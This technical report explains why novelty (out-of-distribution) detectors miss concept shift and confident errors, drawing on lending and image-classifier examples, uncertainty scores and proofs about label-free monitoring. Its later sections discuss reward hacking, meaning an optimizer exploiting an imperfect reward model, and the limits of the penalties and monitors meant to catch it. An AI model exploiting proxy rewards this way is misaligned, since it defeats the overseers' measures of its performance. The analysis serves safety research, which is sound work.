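# Why novelty detection misses concept shift and familiar-looking errors

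## Unfamiliar inputs, changed answers and exploited proxies

Novelty detection, which most machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection, is a safeguard for models that learn from examples. A detector compares each new input with the model's training data and computes a novelty score, which should rise as the input becomes less like that data. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops relying on the model and can withhold the answer, call in a person or fall back on a simpler method. The safeguard relies on the common observation that models do well on data resembling their training data and worse on other data.

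Models also fail on inputs that look ordinary, either because the right answer has changed since training or because the model never learned it. A score that measures only how unusual an input looks can't detect either kind of failure.

### How data can change

Write X for what a model sees of a case and Y for the correct answer. For a lender's model, X might be an applicant's income, credit score and existing debts, and Y whether the borrower later defaults. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

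P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of applicants' details, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an applicant with given details will default. Either can change without the other. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), though the paper uses the term only when P(X) stays the same.

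Suppose the lender has only ever dealt with salaried employees and now starts lending to freelancers. Their applications list irregular incomes that the model has rarely processed, but the risk for any given set of details is the same as before. This is covariate shift, and a novelty score can detect it. Now suppose the applicants are still salaried employees with the same incomes and debts, but interest rates have doubled and household budgets are tighter. People who would have repaid two years ago now default. This is concept shift, and a novelty score based on the application forms can't detect it because the forms look the same as before.

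Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a numerical example with a single input, x. In training, the values of x cluster around −2 and 2, and the correct answer switches from "no" to "yes" near zero. To illustrate covariate shift, they move the clusters to −1 and 1 and keep the rule the same. To illustrate concept shift, they keep the original clusters and change the rule so that "yes" applies only between −2 and 2. The new boundaries run through the middle of both clusters, so the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes" for inputs just above −2 and from "yes" to "no" for inputs just above 2. This affects about half of all cases, so the accuracy of a nearly perfect model falls to about 50%, but the histogram of x does not change.

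In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), both affiliated with the company Stratyfy, trained one default model on Fannie Mae mortgages from 2006 and another on mortgages from 2010, before and after the financial crisis. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly, they argue, because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants, which is a change in P(X). Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, but the 2006 model predicted a rate of only 2.4% from the recorded details of the 2010 borrowers in that group. Lesnik and Schäfer take the difference between the predicted and actual 2010 rates as evidence that the crisis had made people with the same details riskier.

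That is plausible, but it assumes that the 2006 model was right about such people in 2006. If the model had always understated the risk of the kind of low-score borrowers who could still get a loan in 2010, the same gap would appear even if P(Y|X) had not changed.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) studies LendingClub loans, whose default rate rose from 15.6% for 2013 loans to 23.3% for 2016 loans. Models trained on the 2013 loans still ranked later borrowers by risk about as well as before, and shifting all their predictions by one constant (on the log-odds scale) corrected most of the error in the probabilities. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the available data cannot identify the cause. When they altered some labels to check their tests, the tests detected only the larger alterations,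 so they could have missed a subtler change in the relation between borrowers' details and default.

### Wrong all along

A familiar-looking error is a wrong prediction on an input with a low novelty score. Concept shift can produce many such errors, because the correct answers change and the model keeps giving the old ones. These errors can also occur without any shift. The lender's model might have underrated the risk of people with many store cards from its first day in use, because a rule that fitted everyone else fitted them badly.

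Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a traffic-sign detector with the same kind of flaw. Its developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting model happens not to learn one particular sign. A model can also misclassify its own training data, even though no inputs are more familiar to it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, used an image classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

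Testing a model on held-back data before it goes into use can reveal an error that was there from the start, but not one caused by a later concept shift, because the test labels predate the change.

The four cells show whether an input is familiar or novel and whether the prediction is right or wrong. A novelty alarm fires in the bottom two. The percentages come from an experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026). They ran a runway detector for landing aircraft, alongside a simple novelty monitor, on 2,212 synthetic images of runways the detector had never seen.

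| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm, and none needed (64.8% of images) | No alarm: a familiar-looking error (16.1%) |
| **Novel input** | False alarm (15.0%) | Useful alarm (4.1%) |

Pure concept shift moves cases from the top left cell to the top right. No case changes rows, so the number of alarms stays the same.

In the runway test, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of all images, about 21% of those that set off the monitor's alarm and about 20% of those that did not. Rejecting images at random would have done nearly as well as using the monitor. The monitor was deliberately simple, checking four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), and it did respond to changes in them. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images and the monitor rejected every image,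 including those the detector still got right.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution, and tested it on two network designs and 27 sets of novel images. When the novel images showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most trials. It missed more when the images were novel because of blur, brightness or deliberate tampering. The 7% figure also makes the detector look more useful than it is, because a network is bound to be wrong about an object it has no label for, so every such image in the test adds an error that a perfect detector is certain to catch.

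All these shares depend on the alarm's threshold. To compare scores without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The result depends on which cases count as bad. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, like most work on novelty detection, counts inputs from outside the training distribution as bad, whether or not the model gets them wrong. For a safeguard, the bad cases should be the wrong predictions. Scored that way, with ties counting as half, the runway alarm has an AUROC of about 0.51.

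### Another meaning of "concept shift"

Computer vision papers often use "concept shift" and "semantic shift" differently, to mean that objects of a new class have appeared. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) train a classifier on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and treat pictures from the non-overlapping classes of CIFAR100 as concept shift. They start from Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. They concede that this rarely happens with images, and require only that P(X) stay approximately the same.

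*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines concept shift as a change in P(Y|X), with or without a change in P(X), but its example is a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Hodge and colleagues keep the strict definition but group concept shift with new classes under the heading of semantic shift.

A fox may look much like a dog, but it is a new input, so a novelty score has something to detect, unlike with the salaried applicant whose mortgage has become unaffordable. Good results at detecting "concept shift" in the vision sense are therefore no evidence about concept shift as defined above. Moreno-Torres and colleagues were already criticizing this confusion of terms in 2012, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) records "virtual concept drift" as a common name for what this report calls covariate shift.

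### Proxies, and an agent that knows its limits

So far the model has only made predictions. Matters get harder when someone, or some program, acts to push a score up.

A proxy is a measurable score that people optimize in place of the true value they care about. The loan example already contains one. As Shoeibi and colleagues point out, a recorded default stands in for credit risk and does not measure creditworthiness directly. If the lender pays branch managers a bonus for low recorded defaults, a manager can earn it by choosing borrowers more carefully, or by rolling each failing loan into a new one shortly before the default would be recorded. The second method is proxy exploitation, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the true value, or that lower it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this is usually called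 reward hacking. On paper, the rolled-over loans are ordinary loans to existing customers.

AI developers rely on proxies because their real goals are hard to check. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of wanting a language model's responses to be helpful and accurate, which people can judge only with care and time. OpenAI therefore trains a second model to predict those human preferences and uses it as the proxy. Models trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs are called reward models. Goodhart's law is a warning from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) states the law's prediction more precisely: past some critical point, further optimization of an imperfect proxy makes true performance worse.

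A reward model that overrates a bad answer has made a wrong prediction, so the four cells also apply to this error. But here an optimizer searches for high-scoring answers, including the overrated ones.

One possible remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its proxy. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having too little data to tell which model is right and shrinks as data accumulate. Uncertainty about the outcome of a fair coin toss is different, because no amount of data removes it. The agent spreads its belief over many candidate reward functions and picks the action with the best expected value across all of them. *AISC team report*, from a project on optimization and Goodhart's law, describes an ideal agent whose beliefs capture all the available information about its goals. Such an agent would anticipate the proxy's overestimates and avoid Goodhart's law as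 far as its knowledge allowed.

In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, a reader suggests that a well-calibrated AI would notice when it had never met a case like the current one, widen its estimates and ask its overseer. On this view, Goodhart's law is largely a matter of distribution shift, and caution about unfamiliar plans would prevent most of the problem.

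Demski doubts this in the post itself, arguing that a weighted average of somewhat wrong reward functions is also somewhat wrong, and that hard optimization may break it too. Suppose the correct function has weight w in the agent's beliefs, and all the functions range from 0 to 1. An action that scores 1 on the correct function and 0 on all the others has an expected value of w. An action with the reverse scores has an expected value of 1 − w, so the agent prefers it whenever w is below one half. Demski grants that this is the worst case. Candidates that fit the same evidence will tend to agree on a lot, so few actions will score well on all of them but one. He also objects that the agent's beliefs may be confident in a wrong conclusion or may leave out the correct function altogether, which is harder to answer.

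The reader's answer to this last point is that the true preferences need not be among the candidates, provided that whenever they would veto a plan, at least one candidate does too. Demski thought the idea worth making precise. The hope therefore depends on the agent being unsure in the right places. This is likely in unfamiliar territory, because candidates that agree on the data can disagree where there is none. It is unlikely for the rolled-over loans. If an agent learned its candidates from the lender's records, all of them were fitted to thousands of such loans marked as repaid, and each further record makes the agent more certain that these loans are good.

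## What a novelty score computes and why new labels cannot move it

Most novelty scores are functions of a new input x and information kept from training, such as stored examples, class averages or network weights. A lender can compute the score for a loan application as soon as it arrives. The lender finds out whether the applicant repays only a year or two later, and the function does not take that outcome as an input.

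If the lender later retrains the model on the new labels, some novelty scores still don't depend on them. Others can rise or fall, and a score can fall just when the labels contradict each other.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a method for fitting a function to data that also produces error bars. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs should go together. A common kernel is exp(−½|x − x′|²), which is nearly 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method takes the training inputs, their labels y and a noise variance σ². For a new input x it returns a prediction and a variance:

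mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is the novelty score. Its first term is the uncertainty before any data, and its second is how much the data reduce that uncertainty, which is large when x is close to training inputs. With a single training point and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the point itself, 0.64 one unit away and almost 1 three units away.

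The labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, calls this a property of the Gaussian distribution. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that the same holds for the covariance between the predictions at two different inputs. If someone swapped the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels throughout the lender's records, the predictions would reverse but the error bars would not change.

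This is only true while the hyperparameters stay fixed. These are the noise variance and the kernel's own settings, such as its length-scale, the distance over which the function can change noticeably. Users often choose them by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the labels it was given:

log p(y|X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

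Labels do affect the variance when someone refits the noise or the kernel, so new labels that contradict the old ones can raise it. *Regression* shows how far such fitting can move the noise level, using data generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation (SD) of 0.1. When the length-scale is held at 0.3, the best-fitting noise SD drops to 0.00005, because a wiggly function can pass through nearly every point. When it is held at 3, the noise SD rises to 0.89, because a slowly varying function leaves most of the variation as noise.

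### A hundred labels and a truth that moves

The simplest case for seeing how much refitting would help is a single input with one unknown true value. The model has 100 labels for this input, each equal to the true value plus noise with an SD of 1, and the labels average 2. With a very vague prior, the model's posterior has a mean of 2 and an SD of 1/√100, or 0.1.

Now the true value changes to −1. The prediction is off by 3, or 30 posterior SDs, an error that would essentially never happen if the model's assumptions held. The novelty score stays at 0.1 because the input and the 100 stored labels have not changed.

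Now suppose someone adds 100 new labels, which average −1, to the 100 old ones. The model is built on a single fixed truth, so it pools all 200. Its posterior mean becomes 0.5 and its posterior SD falls to 1/√200, about 0.07. The posterior is now narrower than before, but its mean is wrong by 1.5, or about 21 posterior SDs, for both periods.

Refitting the noise moves the score in the right direction. The pooled labels scatter around 0.5 with a variance of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the estimated noise SD rises from 1 to 1.8 and the posterior SD from 0.07 to 0.13. That is slightly more than the original 0.1, but the error is still about 12 posterior SDs. The refitted model treats a change in the truth as extra noise. Comparing the new labels with the old prediction would immediately show that they average 3 below it, but that is a separate calculation from the variance.

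A model can also allow for drift from the start, for instance by including the date as an input. Its error bars then widen as its labels get older. But with fixed hyperparameters, the error bars widen by the same amount whether or not the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

### Distance in a network's features

For images, distances between raw pixels are of little use, so many detectors measure distance between features, the numbers that a trained network computes in its last layer before the output. The Mahalanobis score works as follows. The developer runs the training images through the network, averages the features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their centres. A new input with features e(x) gets the score

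s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, and the factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where training images hardly vary. Training labels affect the score because they determine which features the network learns and which images go into each average, but labels that arrive later do not change it.

The score fails when the network has not learned the features that make an input novel. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network reached 95% accuracy on the three classes, but its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar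 images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how much a better distance might improve detection. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with a thousand classes, and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector has no novel images to learn from. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. On images of classes outside the thousand, this error exceeded 5% even for the largest network they tried, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data.

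"Irreducible" is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But practical detectors fell well short even of the linear oracle, and much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting one set of novel images, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. In one network they examined more closely, the directions that helped detect one set of novel images made others harder to detect. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right directions.

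All of this concerns new classes, not concept shift. For new classes, Li and colleagues find that the irreducible error shrinks with scale, if slowly. Under pure concept shift there is nothing to shrink it. Give an oracle the loan applications from before and after interest rates doubled, and it will score 0.5 with any features and any amount of data, because both sets come from the same distribution. (Formal results on monitoring without labels build on this fact.)

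The mechanism in the dog example does apply to errors that were there from the start. Training pushes a network to learn features that help predict its training labels, with little pressure to learn others. If the lender's network never learned to use the number of store cards, heavy card users sit in the middle of the cluster of safe borrowers, and their feature distance is as small as that of other borrowers there.

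### Softmax confidence

A classifier's final layer produces one number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and detectors treat a low value as a sign of novelty. It requires no extra computation, and according to Li and colleagues it is still competitive with far more elaborate scores.

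A novelty score goes wrong when a novel input has the features that separate two known classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified many of the dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. The researchers also tested 14 larger networks on three collections of novel images, each time setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of the novel images also passed.

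A detector that relies on confidence also often makes the opposite mistake and flags familiar images as novel. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the network's confidence is low, even though the photographs come from the distribution it trained on. Confidence separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a defect in a novelty detector but less clearly a defect in a safeguard, because a network is more likely to be wrong when two labels compete. Low confidence can therefore expose some familiar-looking errors, though not those the network makes with high confidence.

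Softmax confidence can't reveal confident errors or concept shift. For a loan, it is the model's estimate of P(Y|X), learned from the old labels. If the model gave a salaried applicant a 97% chance of repaying before interest rates doubled, it gives an identical applicant 97% afterwards, so the confidence is as out of date as the prediction it is supposed to check.

### Ensemble disagreement

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compares their predictions. The usual measure of ensemble disagreement is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of network, which Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes as a difference of two entropies:

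disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The entropy H of a set of probabilities is 0 when one outcome is certain and log 2 when two outcomes are equally likely. Disagreement is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks both give a loan a 50% chance of default, both terms are log 2 and the disagreement is 0. If one network gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is log 2. The measure estimates epistemic uncertainty because it subtracts the uncertainty that all the networks share.

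Ensemble disagreement, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, generally depends on the training labels, because they shape every member's weights. Labels outside the training set have no effect on it. After interest rates double, ten networks trained on the old records all still predict that the salaried applicant will repay, and they disagree as little as before.

Retraining on old and new records together may not raise the disagreement between the networks either. If half of the records for a given kind of applicant now show repayment and half show default, all ten networks, if well fitted, predict about 50%. The entropy of each prediction rises, but the disagreement stays near 0. As with the refitted Gaussian process, the change in how applicants repay appears as noise in the labels.

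Disagreement also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch grouped networks into sub-ensembles, averaged the predictions within each, and measured the disagreement between the averages. As the sub-ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement goes to 0. One demonstration used four training points and ten sub-ensembles of up to 64 networks each. The disagreement shrank even in the gaps between the points, where the data don't determine the right answer. Kirsch suspects that one wide network behaves like a sub-ensemble, averaging over many internal parts. He found that disagreement among networks trained on handwritten digits fell as the networks got wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

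Smaller scores need not mean worse detection, though. In the same digit experiment, the AUROC for spotting novel images improved slightly with width. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters. For the largest classifiers, disagreement fell to about 20% of total uncertainty, yet the ensembles became better at detecting classes left out of training. They attribute part of the drop to the entropy formula, which forces the disagreement to be smaller than the members' average entropy when an ensemble has few members and all are very confident. Adding members loosens this constraint.

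AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so shrinking all the values together doesn't lower it. But if you subtract the score from a reward, its absolute size matters.

### Prediction error against a frozen network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted game-playing agents to seek out unfamiliar situations, and devised a novelty score that needs no labels of any kind. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each input x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the inputs met so far, learning to reproduce the target's list. The score is the squared difference between the two:

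s(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂ is the predictor. The error should be small near inputs on which the predictor has practised and large elsewhere. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and the error on fresh examples of that digit fell as its share of the training set rose.

A prediction error can have causes other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list four sources of error: too little similar data, a target that is itself random, a predictor unable to express the target function, and training that fails to find a good predictor. Using a deterministic target with an architecture the predictor can match rules out the second and third, but failed training can still cause false alarms.

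The method can also fail if the predictor becomes so good that it copies the target everywhere, including on inputs it was not trained on, because the score would then vanish. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this with the digits. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) says the method has two serious drawbacks, which are that the signal fades over time and that the random network needs proper initialization.

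For a lender, the predictor would train only on application forms, so the score would be the same whether every applicant had repaid, none had, or nobody had recorded the outcomes.

The error against the frozen network is closely related to ensemble disagreement. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse infinitely wide networks, an idealization in which training can be solved exactly. They prove that, in this limit, the expected error equals the variance among the members of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. The ensemble's members train on labels to minimize squared error, but the formula for their variance contains only the inputs. With a specially constructed target, the error's variance has the form k(x, x) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*, which is the Gaussian-process formula without the noise term.

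In this idealized setting, even when an ensemble is retrained on new labels, its variance doesn't depend on those labels. Real networks have finite width, and labels shape the features they learn. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the result holds for real networks, although in tests on small networks the match improved as width increased. Their formula is also hard to reconcile with Kirsch's suggestion that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. In the formula, part of each network's random starting function remains wherever the data do not correct it, so the ensemble members still disagree there.

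### Uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against epistemic uncertainty as a novelty score. With unlimited ordinary training data, the correct parameters would be known and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure of novelty, no input would then be novel, which is absurd.

They back this up with an experiment on a different set of three classes: airplanes, dogs and trucks. They fitted a single linear layer to the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and approximated the uncertainty about that layer's weights with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the Gaussian narrowed and the detection of novel images got worse, approaching that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

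By contrast, *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports that more training data widened the gap in uncertainty between familiar images and two novel sets, one of ImageNet photographs and one of familiar images with heavy speckle noise. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew but was considerably higher on test points far from the training data.

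The choice of model probably explains much of the conflict. A linear layer on fixed features has relatively few weights, so enough ordinary data determine all of them, and with them the predictions for distant inputs. In a Gaussian process with a local kernel, the variance far from the data stays at its starting level, however many training points there are elsewhere. Li and colleagues' argument therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty can vanish on novel inputs, but not that it must.

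The experiments do not conflict on familiar inputs. Every one of these models becomes more certain where its data are dense, which is where concept shift and familiar-looking errors cause harm. The other experiments therefore support the part of the argument that carries over from new classes to changed answers.

### Subtracting uncertainty from a reward

So far the scores have served as alarms. When a system optimizes a proxy, a score can also serve as a penalty. Instead of the proxy reward r, the system maximizes

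r − λu

where u is an uncertainty or novelty score and λ sets how much it counts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this to a language model that generates many responses and keeps the one with the best score. Their u adapts random network distillation: a predictor learns to reproduce the internal features of a frozen reward model on typical responses, and its error on a new response becomes the penalty. Penalties of this sort have reduced reward hacking in some experiments. The predictor trains without any judgments of quality, so if the reward model overrates a typical kind of response, u stays small and the response keeps nearly its full score.

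How large should λ be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer from a worst case. They replace the single reward for a response with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays a price of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The adversary's best choice is to reweight p by exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expected reward under that choice, with the price added, is the effective reward:

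effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the expression simplifies to

μ − σ²/(2β)

This has the form r − λu, with the mean as r, the variance as u and λ = 1/(2β). Some rules that developers already used are special cases. When β is very large, the adversary can do almost nothing and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches 0, the effective reward becomes the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score among its members.

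If eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8. The effective reward is about 0.70 when β is 1 and about 0.16 when β is 0.1. The Gaussian version is only an approximation and can overshoot. At β = 0.05 it gives −0.8, below all ten scores. Hahami and colleagues describe the same problem but still recommend the Gaussian version as the default, because ensembles of three to ten members are too small to estimate the finer shape of p. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

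They also stress that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution of rewards used to compute it. If all ten reward models give the response a reward of 1, the formula returns 1 for every value of β. The same thing happens with the rolled-over loans, which every candidate reward function learned to score as repaid.

The penalty does hardly any better when the posterior is narrow but wrong. If the value in the 100-label example is a reward, its posterior has a mean of 2 and an SD of 0.1, while the true value has moved to −1. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.005, so the effective reward is 1.995. Lowering the effective reward to −1 would require reducing β to 1/600. The penalty for an unfamiliar option with a posterior SD of 1 would then be 300, so correcting one familiar mistake would make the system reject almost anything new.

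## What can be proved about monitoring without labels

A short argument shows that no monitor that reads only inputs responds to pure concept shift. This includes every novelty score, however it works.

### The basic limit

A label-free monitor takes a batch of inputs X and computes a result T(X). The result could be an average novelty score, an estimate of the model's accuracy, or simply 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. The model's own predictions can feed into T, because the model computes them from X. For any set B of possible results,

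P(T(X) ∈ B) = P(X ∈ T⁻¹(B))

where T⁻¹(B) is the set of batches that give a result in B. The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of X. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), whatever happens to P(Y|X). An alarm therefore goes off exactly as often after a pure concept shift as before it.

Any estimate of the model's accuracy made without labels can be off by at least 50 percentage points, however many forms the lender collects. To see why, compare two possible worlds in which the same people send the lender the same forms. The model is right about every applicant in the first world and, because every outcome is reversed, wrong about every applicant in the second. A label-free estimate a is the same in both worlds, so it is too low by 1 − a in the first and too high by a in the second. These errors add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

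X has to include everything the monitor reads. If a lender also tracks the central bank's interest rate, one of its inputs changed when rates doubled, but inferring more defaults from higher rates requires an assumption about borrowers. The distribution of the whole batch also has to stay the same, including any links between forms. If people who default tend to apply for a second loan a few months later, a change in who defaults also changes the later applications.

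When P(X) changes slightly, an alarm that sees only inputs can beat chance, but only by a limited amount. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The alarm going off is one such event, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between batches before and after the shift. For n independent inputs, this is at most n times the distance δ for a single input. If δ is 0.0005, an alarm based on 100 applications can do at most five percentage points better than chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that rank stocks. When δ is zero, no way of combining the models' per-stock error scores beats chance.

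### Failing models with steady monitors

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used a dataset of 1.37 million LendingClub loans to train a simple model of loan defaults on the 2008 loans and monitor it on those of the next ten years. Four label-free metrics tracked the applicants' details, the model's risk scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of the 2009 loans, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, without changing the applicants' details. This did not change any of the four metrics in any year.

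This result was inevitable, because any other would have meant that labels were leaking into the monitoring software. Solozobov calls it a "structural verification". In a companion study of online fraud, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), relabelling fraud as legitimate cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%, and the monitoring system detected nothing in any of five periods.

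*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. Full-strength concept shift lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The proof predicts no real difference on the tenth either, so the larger gap there presumably came from chance or from something in the set-up that changed the inputs.

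### Estimating accuracy without labels

A lender may want to know how accurate the model is now, not just whether something has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new P(X) perfectly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if those facts, plus some assumption about the shift, determine the new P(Y|X). Since knowing the new P(Y|X) also means knowing the best possible predictor, estimating a model's accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best model.

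Different assumptions can fit the same data and give different answers. Suppose 250 of a lender's last 1,000 borrowers defaulted. Low credit scores were recorded for 200 of the 250 who defaulted and 150 of the 750 who repaid. A model that predicts default for every low score was right about 800 of the 1,000. In the next batch of 1,000 borrowers, 500 have low scores, and nobody knows yet who will repay.

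Under covariate shift, the risk at each credit score stays the same, so about 57% of people with low scores and about 8% of the rest will default. This gives 324 defaults and about 75% accuracy. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, so 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers still have low scores. The 500 low scores then imply 500 defaults, and the accuracy is 80%. The applications alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

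Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping Gaussians. They state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, but the errors are equal in some symmetric cases. Their conclusion that no method works for all kinds of shift requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" also proposes a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It finds the confidence level below which the share of old cases equals the model's old error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that level as the estimated new error rate. On a range of shifted datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But its estimate for new cases still depends only on their inputs, so in the example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, where the rule linking inputs to labels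 changes and the inputs do not, the estimated accuracy would stay near 100% after the true accuracy had fallen to 50%.

Even under covariate shift, where each input keeps the same answer, a model can fail on inputs that look familiar. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) places points at small, equal distances along a line. The training data are every second point, all with the answer 0, and the new data are the points in between, all with the answer 1. No input appears in both sets, so no input's answer has changed and covariate shift holds. A model fitted to the training data predicts 0 almost everywhere and gets nearly all the new points wrong. Every new point lies right next to a training point, so a distance-based novelty score would rate it as ordinary.

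The example is contrived, since answers rarely alternate like this, but it shows that a guarantee needs further assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues consider two: that the old and new inputs have similar distributions, and that a single rule from the model's class is accurate on both. They prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn successfully under covariate shift and only one of these assumptions. Unlike the theorems of Garg and colleagues, which are about evaluating an existing predictor, theirs are about learning a good one.

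Several assumptions make label-free monitoring possible again:

| Assumption | What it allows | When it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with new inputs inside the range of the old ones | Weighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs | The lender changes which applications it accepts, using only details on the form |
| Label shift | Inferring how common each answer is now, then weighting old cases by answer | The answer causes the inputs, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same |
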